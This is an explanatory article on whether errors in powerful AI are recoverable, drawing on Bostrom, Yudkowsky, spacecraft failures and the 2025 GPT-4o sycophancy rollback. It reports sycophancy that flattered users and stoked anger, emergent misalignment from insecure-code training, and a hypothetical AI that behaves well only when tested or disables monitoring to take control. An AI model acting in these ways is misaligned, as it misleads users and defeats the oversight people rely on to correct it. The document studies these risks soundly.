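# Recoverable and unrecoverable errors in AI development: must powerful AI be got right the first time?

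## What makes an error recoverable

Engineers have made most technologies safe by building them, watching them fail and repairing what failed. Aircraft, boilers and medicines all went through this process, and people died during it. People disagree about whether powerful artificial intelligence (AI) can be made safe in the same way. Some researchers and companies expect faults to keep appearing in systems weak enough for people to correct, so that developers learn from each generation of AI how to build the next. Others expect that some early mistake with a system strong enough to take control from people would leave nobody able to correct it.

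A recoverable error is one that people can still notice, correct and move on from, even if some of the harm is irreversible. An unrecoverable error removes the ability to correct it, or permanently destroys most of what people could have achieved.

### Irreversible harm and unrecoverable error

An error can cause a great deal of irreversible harm and still be recoverable. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but investigators could still study the plant, and governments and chemical companies elsewhere could change their rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), lists Bhopal with Chernobyl, the two world wars and AIDS. He writes that people formed their attitudes to risk by trial and error on disasters like these, and that humanity as a whole survived all of them.

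Bostrom divides disasters into "endurable" ones, where people can recover or find ways to live with the aftermath, and "terminal" ones, which kill or permanently cripple their victims. The same event can be endurable for one group and terminal for another. His example is a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, which would be endurable for humanity but could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. So a claim that an error is recoverable is incomplete until somebody says for whom. In the dispute about AI, the answer is usually a whole society or humanity.

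*Calamity Theory*, a book criticizing this literature, objects in its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, that Bostrom sets the bar for his top category of risk "unnecessarily high" and treats mass suffering as a lesser class of problem. The objection has some force, because ranking risks this way can draw attention away from mass suffering. But Bostrom also writes that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, and his top category includes more than extinction.

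Bostrom calls that category existential risk, which he defines as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rewords the non-extinction half as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His examples include a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out.

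Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why finality matters so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only extinction would end a history that could continue for another billion years.

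It is hard to show that an error is permanent. Bostrom says that people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves imagines a global dictatorship whose technology makes it very likely to last as long as humanity does, with around a 1% chance of being overthrown. If "unrecoverable" meant strictly impossible to escape, this regime would not qualify, and hardly anything else would, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, that is, by how much probability an event moves from far better futures to far worse ones. On that view, calling an error unrecoverable is a judgement about probability, made before the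 outcome is known.

Which errors count as unrecoverable depends partly on values. In Bostrom's 2013 classification, extinction and permanent stagnation are matters of fact, but he also includes futures in which humanity reaches the limits of technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. Whether a future is dismal depends on what one thinks a good future contains, so two people with identical forecasts can disagree about which outcomes are catastrophes. A person's or policy's *unrecoverable set* is the set of failures that the person or policy treats as unrecoverable, and much of the disagreement over AI is about what belongs in it. Bostrom advises people unsure of their values to preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, which amounts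 to keeping errors correctable.

### Trial and error, for and against

People can't learn from an error that leaves no one able to act on the lesson. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." He argued that the usual method of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable for these risks. People would instead have to foresee dangers that had not yet occurred, act decisively against them, and accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks of doing so. Ord agrees and wants institutions that will prevent such a catastrophe from ever happening.

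In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that learning from error is usually the better strategy. He calls this strategy resilience, in which many people try things, some fail, and everyone gets better at coping. The alternative is anticipation, in which a central authority tries to block errors before they happen. He calls the extreme version of this policy "trial without error".

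James Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) summarizes Wildavsky's argument. Nobody can be certain in advance what a new technology will do. The same objects and acts bring both safety and danger, so banning them for their dangers also forgoes protection that people would have discovered through use. A system as a whole stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the rule of sacrifice. Preventing every small failure therefore takes away the system's ability to adapt to new dangers. Wildavsky expected prevention to do more harm than good unless people could both predict a danger and know what to do about it.

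Wildavsky's letter *Trial Without Error* is dated 1 April 1979, four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began. In it, he denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

Short accepts a fair amount of this but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Many supposedly new hazards are old ones that scientists discovered only recently, often through public-health monitoring that governments might never have set up if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. Wildavsky also adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about who suffers the harms. Backup parts protect a system only if they fail independently, which they often don't in large, tightly coupled systems.

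For AI, the condition to watch is whether failures are independent. The rule of sacrifice works as long as a failure stays inside the part that failed. If one company goes bankrupt or one reactor shuts down, other companies or reactor operators can learn from it. Bostrom is writing about failures of the whole, which leave no others to learn. Wildavsky recognized this exception early. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". They also warned that the possible nightmares are potentially limitless, and that a society can use up its resources on evils that never arrive.

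Wildavsky and Bostrom agree more than their slogans suggest, but they disagree about harms that would be both unrecoverable and poorly understood. Wildavsky favours resilience because people don't know what is coming, while Bostrom rules it out because there would be no chance to recover. The harms from powerful AI may well be of this kind.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies a sharper version of Bostrom's argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He claims that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could permanently disempower humanity (in his account, kill everyone) if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. He grants that developers can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that they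 cannot learn from an error that kills them.

OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). A developer following this policy releases successively stronger systems, so that it can correct faults that show up in use before the next release. OpenAI proposed this to reduce the number of situations in which people get only one chance to get AI right, which suggests that it took the possibility of such situations seriously.

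### Comparing three times

None of these writers gives a rule for sorting one actual case from another. The cases in later sections go through a simple test devised for the purpose, which compares three lengths of time:

- *D*, the detection delay: the time between an error and its discovery by someone able to act on it.
- *C*, the correction time: how long it then takes to put a working fix in place.
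- *L*, the time between the error and the loss of the correction channel, which is the working means by which people can change, withdraw or stop a system.

An error is recoverable if D + C < L.

Suppose a family accidentally deletes a folder of photographs, and their storage company keeps deleted files for 30 days. If someone notices on day 12 and restoring the files takes one day, the family gets the photographs back on day 13. If someone notices on day 28 and restoring them takes three days, the restoration would not finish until day 31, after the company's scheduled purge. The photographs are then lost, even though the files still existed when the family found the mistake.

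Usually nobody knows in advance when an error will be discovered, so the test gives a probability of recovery. Suppose the family opens the folder once every 60 days, and the accidental deletion is equally likely to happen at any time between two openings. If restoration takes one day, they must notice within 29 days, which has a 29/60, or about 48%, chance of happening. Instant restoration would raise the chance only to 50%. It would be close to 100% if the company kept deleted files for 90 days, or if it sent an automatic message after every deletion and somebody read it. In this case, speeding up the repair is nearly useless, and the family would gain more by noticing sooner or having deleted files kept longer.

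An error can become unrecoverable because of a later action rather than at a fixed date. In *When you can't press undo again*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recalls writing code during his doctorate in Mathematica, mathematical software that then let users undo only their latest edit, so making another edit put an earlier mistake out of reach. He became much more careful and planned several moves ahead, as if he were playing chess. (He notes that some AI coding tools have since wiped entire databases, with no way to undo the damage.) Bostrom advises similar foresight about existential risks, but people facing those risks can't develop it as Kucharski did, through years of small mistakes with minor consequences.

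AI cases are harder than the photograph case. The storage company can state its 30 days in the terms of service, but nobody can look up L for an AI system. The error may also shorten L, for example if a misaligned AI disables the monitoring that people would use to find the fault. The channel may even close before anyone knows there was an error. Greaves considers a dictatorship that has become permanent without anyone having evidence of it, and is inclined to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime became permanent, not when people found out.

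The size of the harm does not enter into the test at all. Bhopal passes it.

### Four questions that divide people

People can accept everything above and still reach opposite conclusions about AI, because they give different answers to four questions.

People disagree about whether there is a point of no return. In his essay, Yudkowsky treats it as close to certain that somebody will build an AI able to kill everyone. Those who expect power to stay spread across many people, institutions and machines may doubt that any single system will ever be able to do that, and so may doubt that L runs out at any particular moment. Others worry about a gradual loss of control, with no identifiable moment when it happens.

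Transfer is how well lessons from weaker or safely tested systems hold for stronger or deployed ones. If transfer is good, developers can reach the first critical try well prepared, and the lack of a second attempt matters much less. Developers who deploy iteratively are betting that transfer is good enough. Yudkowsky thinks it is poor and expects many of the dangerous faults to appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

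Recovery also depends on whether people detect faults in time, and Ord describes a case in which the public took decades to learn of one. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire. B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain also needed, and Arkhipov refused. Outsiders who might have pressed for better safeguards did not learn of the incident for longer than many weapons stay in service.

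Finally, recovery depends on whether people act on what they see. A warning shot is a survivable failure serious enough to change what developers or governments do, but many survivable failures change nothing. Bostrom gave reasons in 2002 to expect slow reactions to existential risks. Nobody has ever witnessed an existential catastrophe, so people's fear of one is probably badly calibrated. Protection against one benefits everybody, whoever pays for it, so markets may supply too little. If he is right, C can be long even when D is short. He also noted that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union well in advance, and it happened anyway.

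## Space probes and nuclear tests: engineering without a second attempt

Engineers sometimes have to build a machine that nobody will be able to reach again. Space probes are the usual example, and the first one in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay Yudkowsky published in May 2026. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In it, he defends his claim about the first critical try, arguing that neither repair mechanisms nor experience with earlier systems would give humanity a second attempt. People who doubt him point to other precedents, such as a faulty space telescope that astronauts repaired and a Moon landing that worked the first time.

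### Viking 1: an update that cut off further updates

Viking 1 landed on Mars on 20 July 1976, on a mission that NASA expected to last 90 days. Six years later it was still sending back photographs and weather readings, but three of its four batteries held much less charge than they once had, and specialists advised NASA to change how the lander discharged them. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, sent the new battery instructions by radio in November 1982. These overwrote the instructions in the computer's memory for aiming the main antenna at Earth, and nobody heard from the lander again.

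The fullest account, in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983), differs from Yudkowsky's in two details. Mudgway dates the commands to 19 November, while Yudkowsky and NASA's page about the mission give 11 November. Yudkowsky also writes that the antenna had been pointing at an orbiter, but controllers had switched off the last Viking orbiter in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth.

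The essay omits a more important detail. One of Viking 1's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna, so every command to the lander and every reply depended on the same aiming instructions. In January 1982 the engineers had prepared for the loss of the second receiver by installing a program that would start transmissions automatically if no command arrived for about two months, but those transmissions would also go out through the main antenna.

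By the previous section's test, L was close to zero, because the error closed the correction channel almost as soon as it took effect. D was about a week; the team first suspected a battery switch and found the overwritten memory on 26 November. They still had some hope, because they calculated that a powerful enough signal should reach the lander even with its antenna pointing the wrong way. Operators left a required opening sequence out of three early transmissions, which made the commands useless, and a transmitter on Earth failed several times during another. By February the team had written software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes, and they sent 312 in one session. They gave up in March 1983, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced one last listening session for May.

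### Mars Observer: a fault that took eleven months to develop

NASA launched Mars Observer, an $813 million orbiter, on 25 September 1992. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, it began to pressurize its propellant tanks. This involved opening valves with small explosive charges, and controllers had arranged for the transmitter to be off in case the shock damaged it. They expected to lose the signal for 14 minutes, but it never came back.

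The investigators therefore had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how they considered about 60 possible causes and eliminated most of them. They thought the most probable cause was a leak. The spacecraft carried a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact. During the eleven-month flight, a gram or two of oxidizer could have seeped backwards through valves meant to stop it and condensed in cold pipes. When helium rushed in to pressurize the tanks, it could have swept the oxidizer into a pipe containing fuel, and the reaction could have burst the pipe. Yudkowsky gives much the same explanation but puts the explosion at an engine restart, which was not due for another 68 hours.

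The board stressed that it had not proved any of this. An Air Force laboratory mixed the two chemicals in similar pipes, and most of the tests produced no pressure surge, though one produced a violent one. A separate review, summarized in JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, reached broadly the same conclusions but also kept computer and transmitter faults on its list of possible causes.

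Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to argue that tests on Earth can't fully reproduce the conditions of a real mission. He is right that nobody could have rehearsed eleven months of weightless flight in a vacuum chamber. But after the loss, JPL tested valves of the same types on the ground, and they leaked. A fairly modest experiment before launch could have revealed the danger. The design came from satellites in Earth orbit, whose pipes stay warm and are regularly flushed. Mars Observer's pipes were cold, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the team had decided to leave the tanks without full pressure until arrival because it expected no major manoeuvres on the way. NASA's board criticized the project for trusting inherited designs too much, but said it could not directly link this weakness to the loss.

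The loss of Mars Observer is good evidence that a proven design can fail in new conditions, but weaker evidence that nobody could have found the fault beforehand.

NASA recovered from the loss of the spacecraft by launching Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 with copies of most of the lost instruments. The new probe worked for a decade, until NASA lost contact with it in November 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *Software glitch suspected in silence of Mars craft* (2007) reported that NASA suspected incorrect software commands, and a NASA review board later found that controllers had sent the faulty commands five months before the loss. Viking 1's engineers had almost no time to act, but here L was five months, and another routine update could have removed the error if anyone had noticed it.

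### What Yudkowsky infers

Yudkowsky thinks of inaccessibility as a permanent property of a space probe, like the weight of an aeroplane. An aeroplane is just as heavy in flight as on the ground, and it will fall if its wings stop working. Similarly, engineers can repair many faults in a probe on Mars by radio, but if the radio link itself fails, they can't reach the probe to fix it.

Viking 1 supports this, though it also shows how useful a repair mechanism can be. JPL sent the lander commands for years, including several rounds of battery maintenance in 1982, and the mission lasted far longer than NASA had planned. How reassuring that is depends on how many updates a system needs and what happens when one goes wrong. Suppose each update has a 1 in 500 chance of destroying the correction channel. The chance of losing the channel within 500 updates is then 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%.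 That may be a sensible risk for a lander that has already outlived its planned mission, but it would be a terrible one if losing the channel meant losing everything. A second channel that fails independently would help a great deal, because engineers could use it to repair the first.

Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to make his other main point, that people can learn a lot from earlier attempts and still not learn enough. NASA had flown previous probes, knew the relevant physics and tested its hardware, and he grants that the mission would have failed much sooner without this. Similarly, he argues that experiments on weaker AI systems may mislead developers, because an AI that reasons well may be able to tell whether it is strong enough to kill people. He compares relying on such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

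He also objects to the reply that a large project contains many small attempts. A company can redesign a shoe many times, but it can go bankrupt only once. France fought many battles against Germany in 1940, but it could not restart the war after losing it.

The essay's strongest claim is that engineers should attempt a project only if they can start with a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons. NASA had such a design when it sent probes to Mars, and used elaborate procedures to deal with surprises. The same engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing, because nobody knows what a working design would look like. Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in the same category. This part of his argument depends on how well people understand AI, which examples of lost spacecraft can't establish.

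### Hubble and Apollo 11

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990, and within about two months astronomers found that it could not focus properly. The manufacturer had polished the main mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, leaving its outer edge about 2 micrometres too flat, roughly a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. NASA's investigators, led by JPL's director Lew Allen, traced the error to a measuring instrument with a lens about 1.3 millimetres out of place. Before launch, other instruments had shown that something was wrong with the mirror, but the manufacturer's staff had dismissed those readings as less accurate.

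Astronauts could not replace Hubble's mirror in orbit, but they could replace its cameras and other instruments, because NASA had designed the telescope for regular visits by the space shuttle. JPL was already building a new camera, and its engineers gave the camera's optics an error equal and opposite to the mirror's. NASA also built a set of small mirrors to correct the light reaching three other instruments, and removed a fourth instrument to make room for it. A shuttle crew installed the camera and the correcting mirrors in December 1993, four months after Mars Observer disappeared, and Hubble's images came out sharp.

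Hubble passes the three-times test easily. D was about two months from launch, C was about three and a half years, and shuttles could reach the telescope for much longer. It helped that the fault was stable and measurable, because once opticians knew the exact shape of the mirror, they could calculate the exact correction. But the correction channel depended on the shuttle programme. Astronauts last visited in 2009, and NASA retired the shuttles two years later, so the same fault would be much harder to correct today. This fits Yudkowsky's view that repair mechanisms only reduce inaccessibility, although the reduction was enough for Hubble.

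If the engine of Apollo 11's lunar module had failed to lift Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin off the Moon in July 1969, nobody could have rescued them. NASA limited what was new in the landing by first practising nearly every step that led up to it. Robotic Surveyor landers had already shown that the ground would support a spacecraft. Apollo 8 carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, Apollo 9 tested the lunar module near Earth the following March, and in May Apollo 10 took one down to about 15 kilometres above the lunar surface before turning back. An earlier ground test, in 1967, had ended in a fire that killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 and led NASA to redesign the spacecraft.

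The rehearsals did not remove every surprise. During the descent, Apollo 11's computer repeatedly raised alarms because it was overloaded. Controllers in Houston had met a similar alarm in a simulation earlier that month and had wrongly called off the simulated landing. After their instructors pointed out the mistake, an engineer named Jack Garman wrote out which alarms were safe to ignore. When the real alarms came, the controllers told the crew to carry on. The cause was new, but they had practised what to do, and the programmers had designed the computer to drop less important tasks when it was overloaded.

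Apollo 11 therefore succeeded on a first critical attempt, at least for the two men who landed, and lessons from earlier flights transferred well. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests treating "first try" as a matter of degree: the first rocket to reach orbit is very different from anything before it, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule is hardly a first try. Apollo 11 falls in between. Only the last 15 kilometres and the time on the surface were new for a crew, and Apollo 10 had flown to that point and could still turn back. Developers who hope to approach powerful AI in small steps need a step like Apollo 10's, close enough to the real thing to be informative and still safe to abandon.

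### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues on the American bomb project whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Nobody could test this safely by trial and error. Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and in July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in New Mexico.

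The best-known version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, a year after that test. The reaction can spread only if, at some temperature the air can reach, fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it through radiation. They did not know the true rate of nitrogen fusion, so they used a very high estimate, close to the most they thought physically possible. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They nevertheless called for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

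The calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is probably the best precedent for getting something right the first time when failure would have been final for everyone. The physicists needed only an upper limit on one quantity and a lower limit on another, which they could derive from the known laws of physics without predicting exactly what would happen in the air around a bomb.

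Eight years later, physicists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, got a different nuclear calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the more common one, lithium-7, would add almost nothing to the explosion. But fast neutrons inside the bomb split lithium-7 and released tritium, which fused and made the explosion much larger.

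Radioactive fallout reached the people of Rongelap Atoll, whom American forces did not evacuate for about two days. It also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Much of the harm to the islanders and the fishermen was irreversible, but the error was recoverable by the definition used here. The physicists learned within minutes that their estimate was wrong, and they exploded the next bomb in the series later that month.

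In *The Precipice*, Ord compares the two calculations and considers one success and one failure far too poor a record to stake humanity's future on, though he does not take it to mean there was a 50% chance of igniting the atmosphere. Castle Bravo's designers made a best estimate and left out a reaction that mattered, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately assumed the worst about the reaction that worried them. A pessimistic limit leaves more room for mistakes than a best estimate, but it can still fail if the real danger comes from something nobody included.

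### Warnings that came too late or went unused

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, to argue that a gradual threat can still move too fast to counter. He says French commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, long enough to move troops into its path. German forces entered the forest on 10 May 1940 and crossed the river Meuse on the far side on 13 May. The French could see the invasion unfolding, but their army reacted more slowly than the Germans advanced, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

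Historians such as Julian Jackson, in *The Fall of France* (2003), do not mainly blame the fortifications for the defeat. France built them partly to push any German attack north into Belgium, where the best French mobile troops would meet it. The plan's great weakness was that those troops, including most of the reserve, rushed into Belgium and left too little behind to deal with a breakthrough at the Meuse. The case also can't show that having a single attempt leads to failure, because Germany had only one attempt too, and its risky plan worked. France could not fight the 1940 campaign again, but its allies survived, learned from the defeat and helped liberate it four years later.

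The designers of the Chernobyl reactor had more than two years' warning of a dangerous flaw but did not fix it before the accident. The reactor's control rods had graphite tips, so lowering them from their highest position could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania observed this in 1983. According to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's 1992 report, the designers told other plants and said they would make changes, but did not make them. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the rods, and the reactor exploded. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type only after the accident.

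### How far the analogy extends to AI

None of these failures was unrecoverable for humanity, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such a failure is. They do show that skilled, well-funded engineers lose systems through errors in the repair mechanism, small differences between test and use, and warnings that nobody acts on. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases that went wrong and left out successful first landings.

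A spacecraft also has no interest in what happens to it. Viking 1 did not resist JPL's attempts to regain control, and Mars Observer's valves did not work differently when engineers were watching. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks readers to imagine a space capsule with a hidden setting that changes how the rest of its software behaves, and that is always on during tests and off whenever astronauts are aboard. An AI that could recognize a test, and had a reason to behave well only during tests, would pose the same problem. The historical cases lack this difficulty, so good test results deserve less trust for such an AI than they did for Apollo. The capsule comparison applies only if an AI is misaligned and able to hide it.

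Other differences favour AI developers. A developer can run the same model on thousands of tasks, save a copy and start again from it, whereas NASA could not fly Mars Observer a thousand times to see how often its pipes burst. A developer that runs a model on its own computers also has much easier access to it than JPL had to a lander on Mars. These advantages are large in everyday use, but Yudkowsky would reply that they disappear in the one case he worries about, where the AI is strong enough to take control of the computers from the people running them.

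Above all, AI developers lack an equivalent of the atmospheric calculation. Physicists could write down what igniting the atmosphere required and show that even pessimistic assumptions fell short of it. Nobody has a similar inequality for whether an AI will try to take control, or for how capable it must be to succeed. Yudkowsky takes this ignorance as a reason not to build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also makes his own near-certainty of disaster difficult to check, since he can't calculate the outcome either. But the burden of proof is on the developers, as it was on the bomb's designers, who had to show that the test was safe without anyone having to prove that it would ignite the atmosphere.

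## A faulty model found and repaired: the GPT-4o rollback and laboratory tests

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users. OpenAI undid the mistake by returning to a saved copy of an earlier version.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version praised people too readily, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

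OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more like those that score well. This update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI had tested this and several other changes separately, and each had seemed beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

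The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The only hint of trouble came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the good scores and the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials.

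By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

D was therefore about three days, counted from the start of the release, and C was about two days for the full repair. Nothing threatened L, because OpenAI had kept the old version and controlled the computers that ran the new one. The error was recoverable by a wide margin. D could have been close to zero if OpenAI had delayed the release to find out what was bothering its testers.

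OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the scores look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It had released this update without much explanation, and said it would announce even subtle updates in future.

### What the rollback did not undo

Plaintiffs in a growing number of lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, killings and mental illness, and many of them blame GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and argued in a court filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT at least contributed to any harm. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died that July. Her mother alleges, in a complaint described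 in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. In August, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and their estates allege that the chatbot fed his delusions.

None of these deaths happened during the few days when the flattering update was in use. If the plaintiffs are right, the fault lay in GPT-4o more generally, and OpenAI's rollback replaced a very sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one. The result of the three-times test is then much less reassuring, because OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and didn't retire it until February 2026, about 21 months later, though it updated the model several times. Even this wider fault would count as recoverable, since OpenAI could still withdraw the model, but withdrawing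 it doesn't help the people who died or their families.

The courts have not settled whether the plaintiffs are right. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve of the cases in San Francisco, and by June there were at least 18. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists open questions, including whether a chatbot is legally a product. A federal judge ruled in April that the Soelberg estate could pursue its own case in parallel, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own state court, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children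 and other vulnerable users at risk. Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, doubts that these cases will transform the industry as the tobacco settlements did.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Users protested again before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI was technically able to withdraw the model throughout, but its customers' attachment to it slowed the withdrawal. A model that pleases people may therefore be particularly hard to withdraw, even when the way it pleases them is the fault that needs correcting.

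### Training out a known fault

A rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. Otherwise developers have to train it out, and for some faults this is surprisingly easy.

A model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a fault called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asked it 44 questions that might draw out bad intentions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Then they trained the misaligned model further on correct code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. (They give the total as 120 examples, though 35 times four is 140.) Training it instead on correct health advice,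 which has nothing to do with code, lowered the figure to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours decreased but did not quite return to normal.

The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. It also gave early warning, rising noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found similar patterns in four other models and brought misaligned models back to near-normal behaviour by adjusting single patterns.

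Wang and colleagues warn that this was an easy case. They already knew what the fault was, it showed up in ordinary questioning, and they could compare the model before and after brief training. They do not claim that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment.

Developers may soon be able to automate much of this repair work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an AI agent that reduced sycophancy and other faults with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a larger version on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, checked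 the score and started again. The score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed, so raising a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75% of the gap. A separate program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method outperformed the humans' proposals on all seven. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison is weak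 evidence of who is the better researcher.

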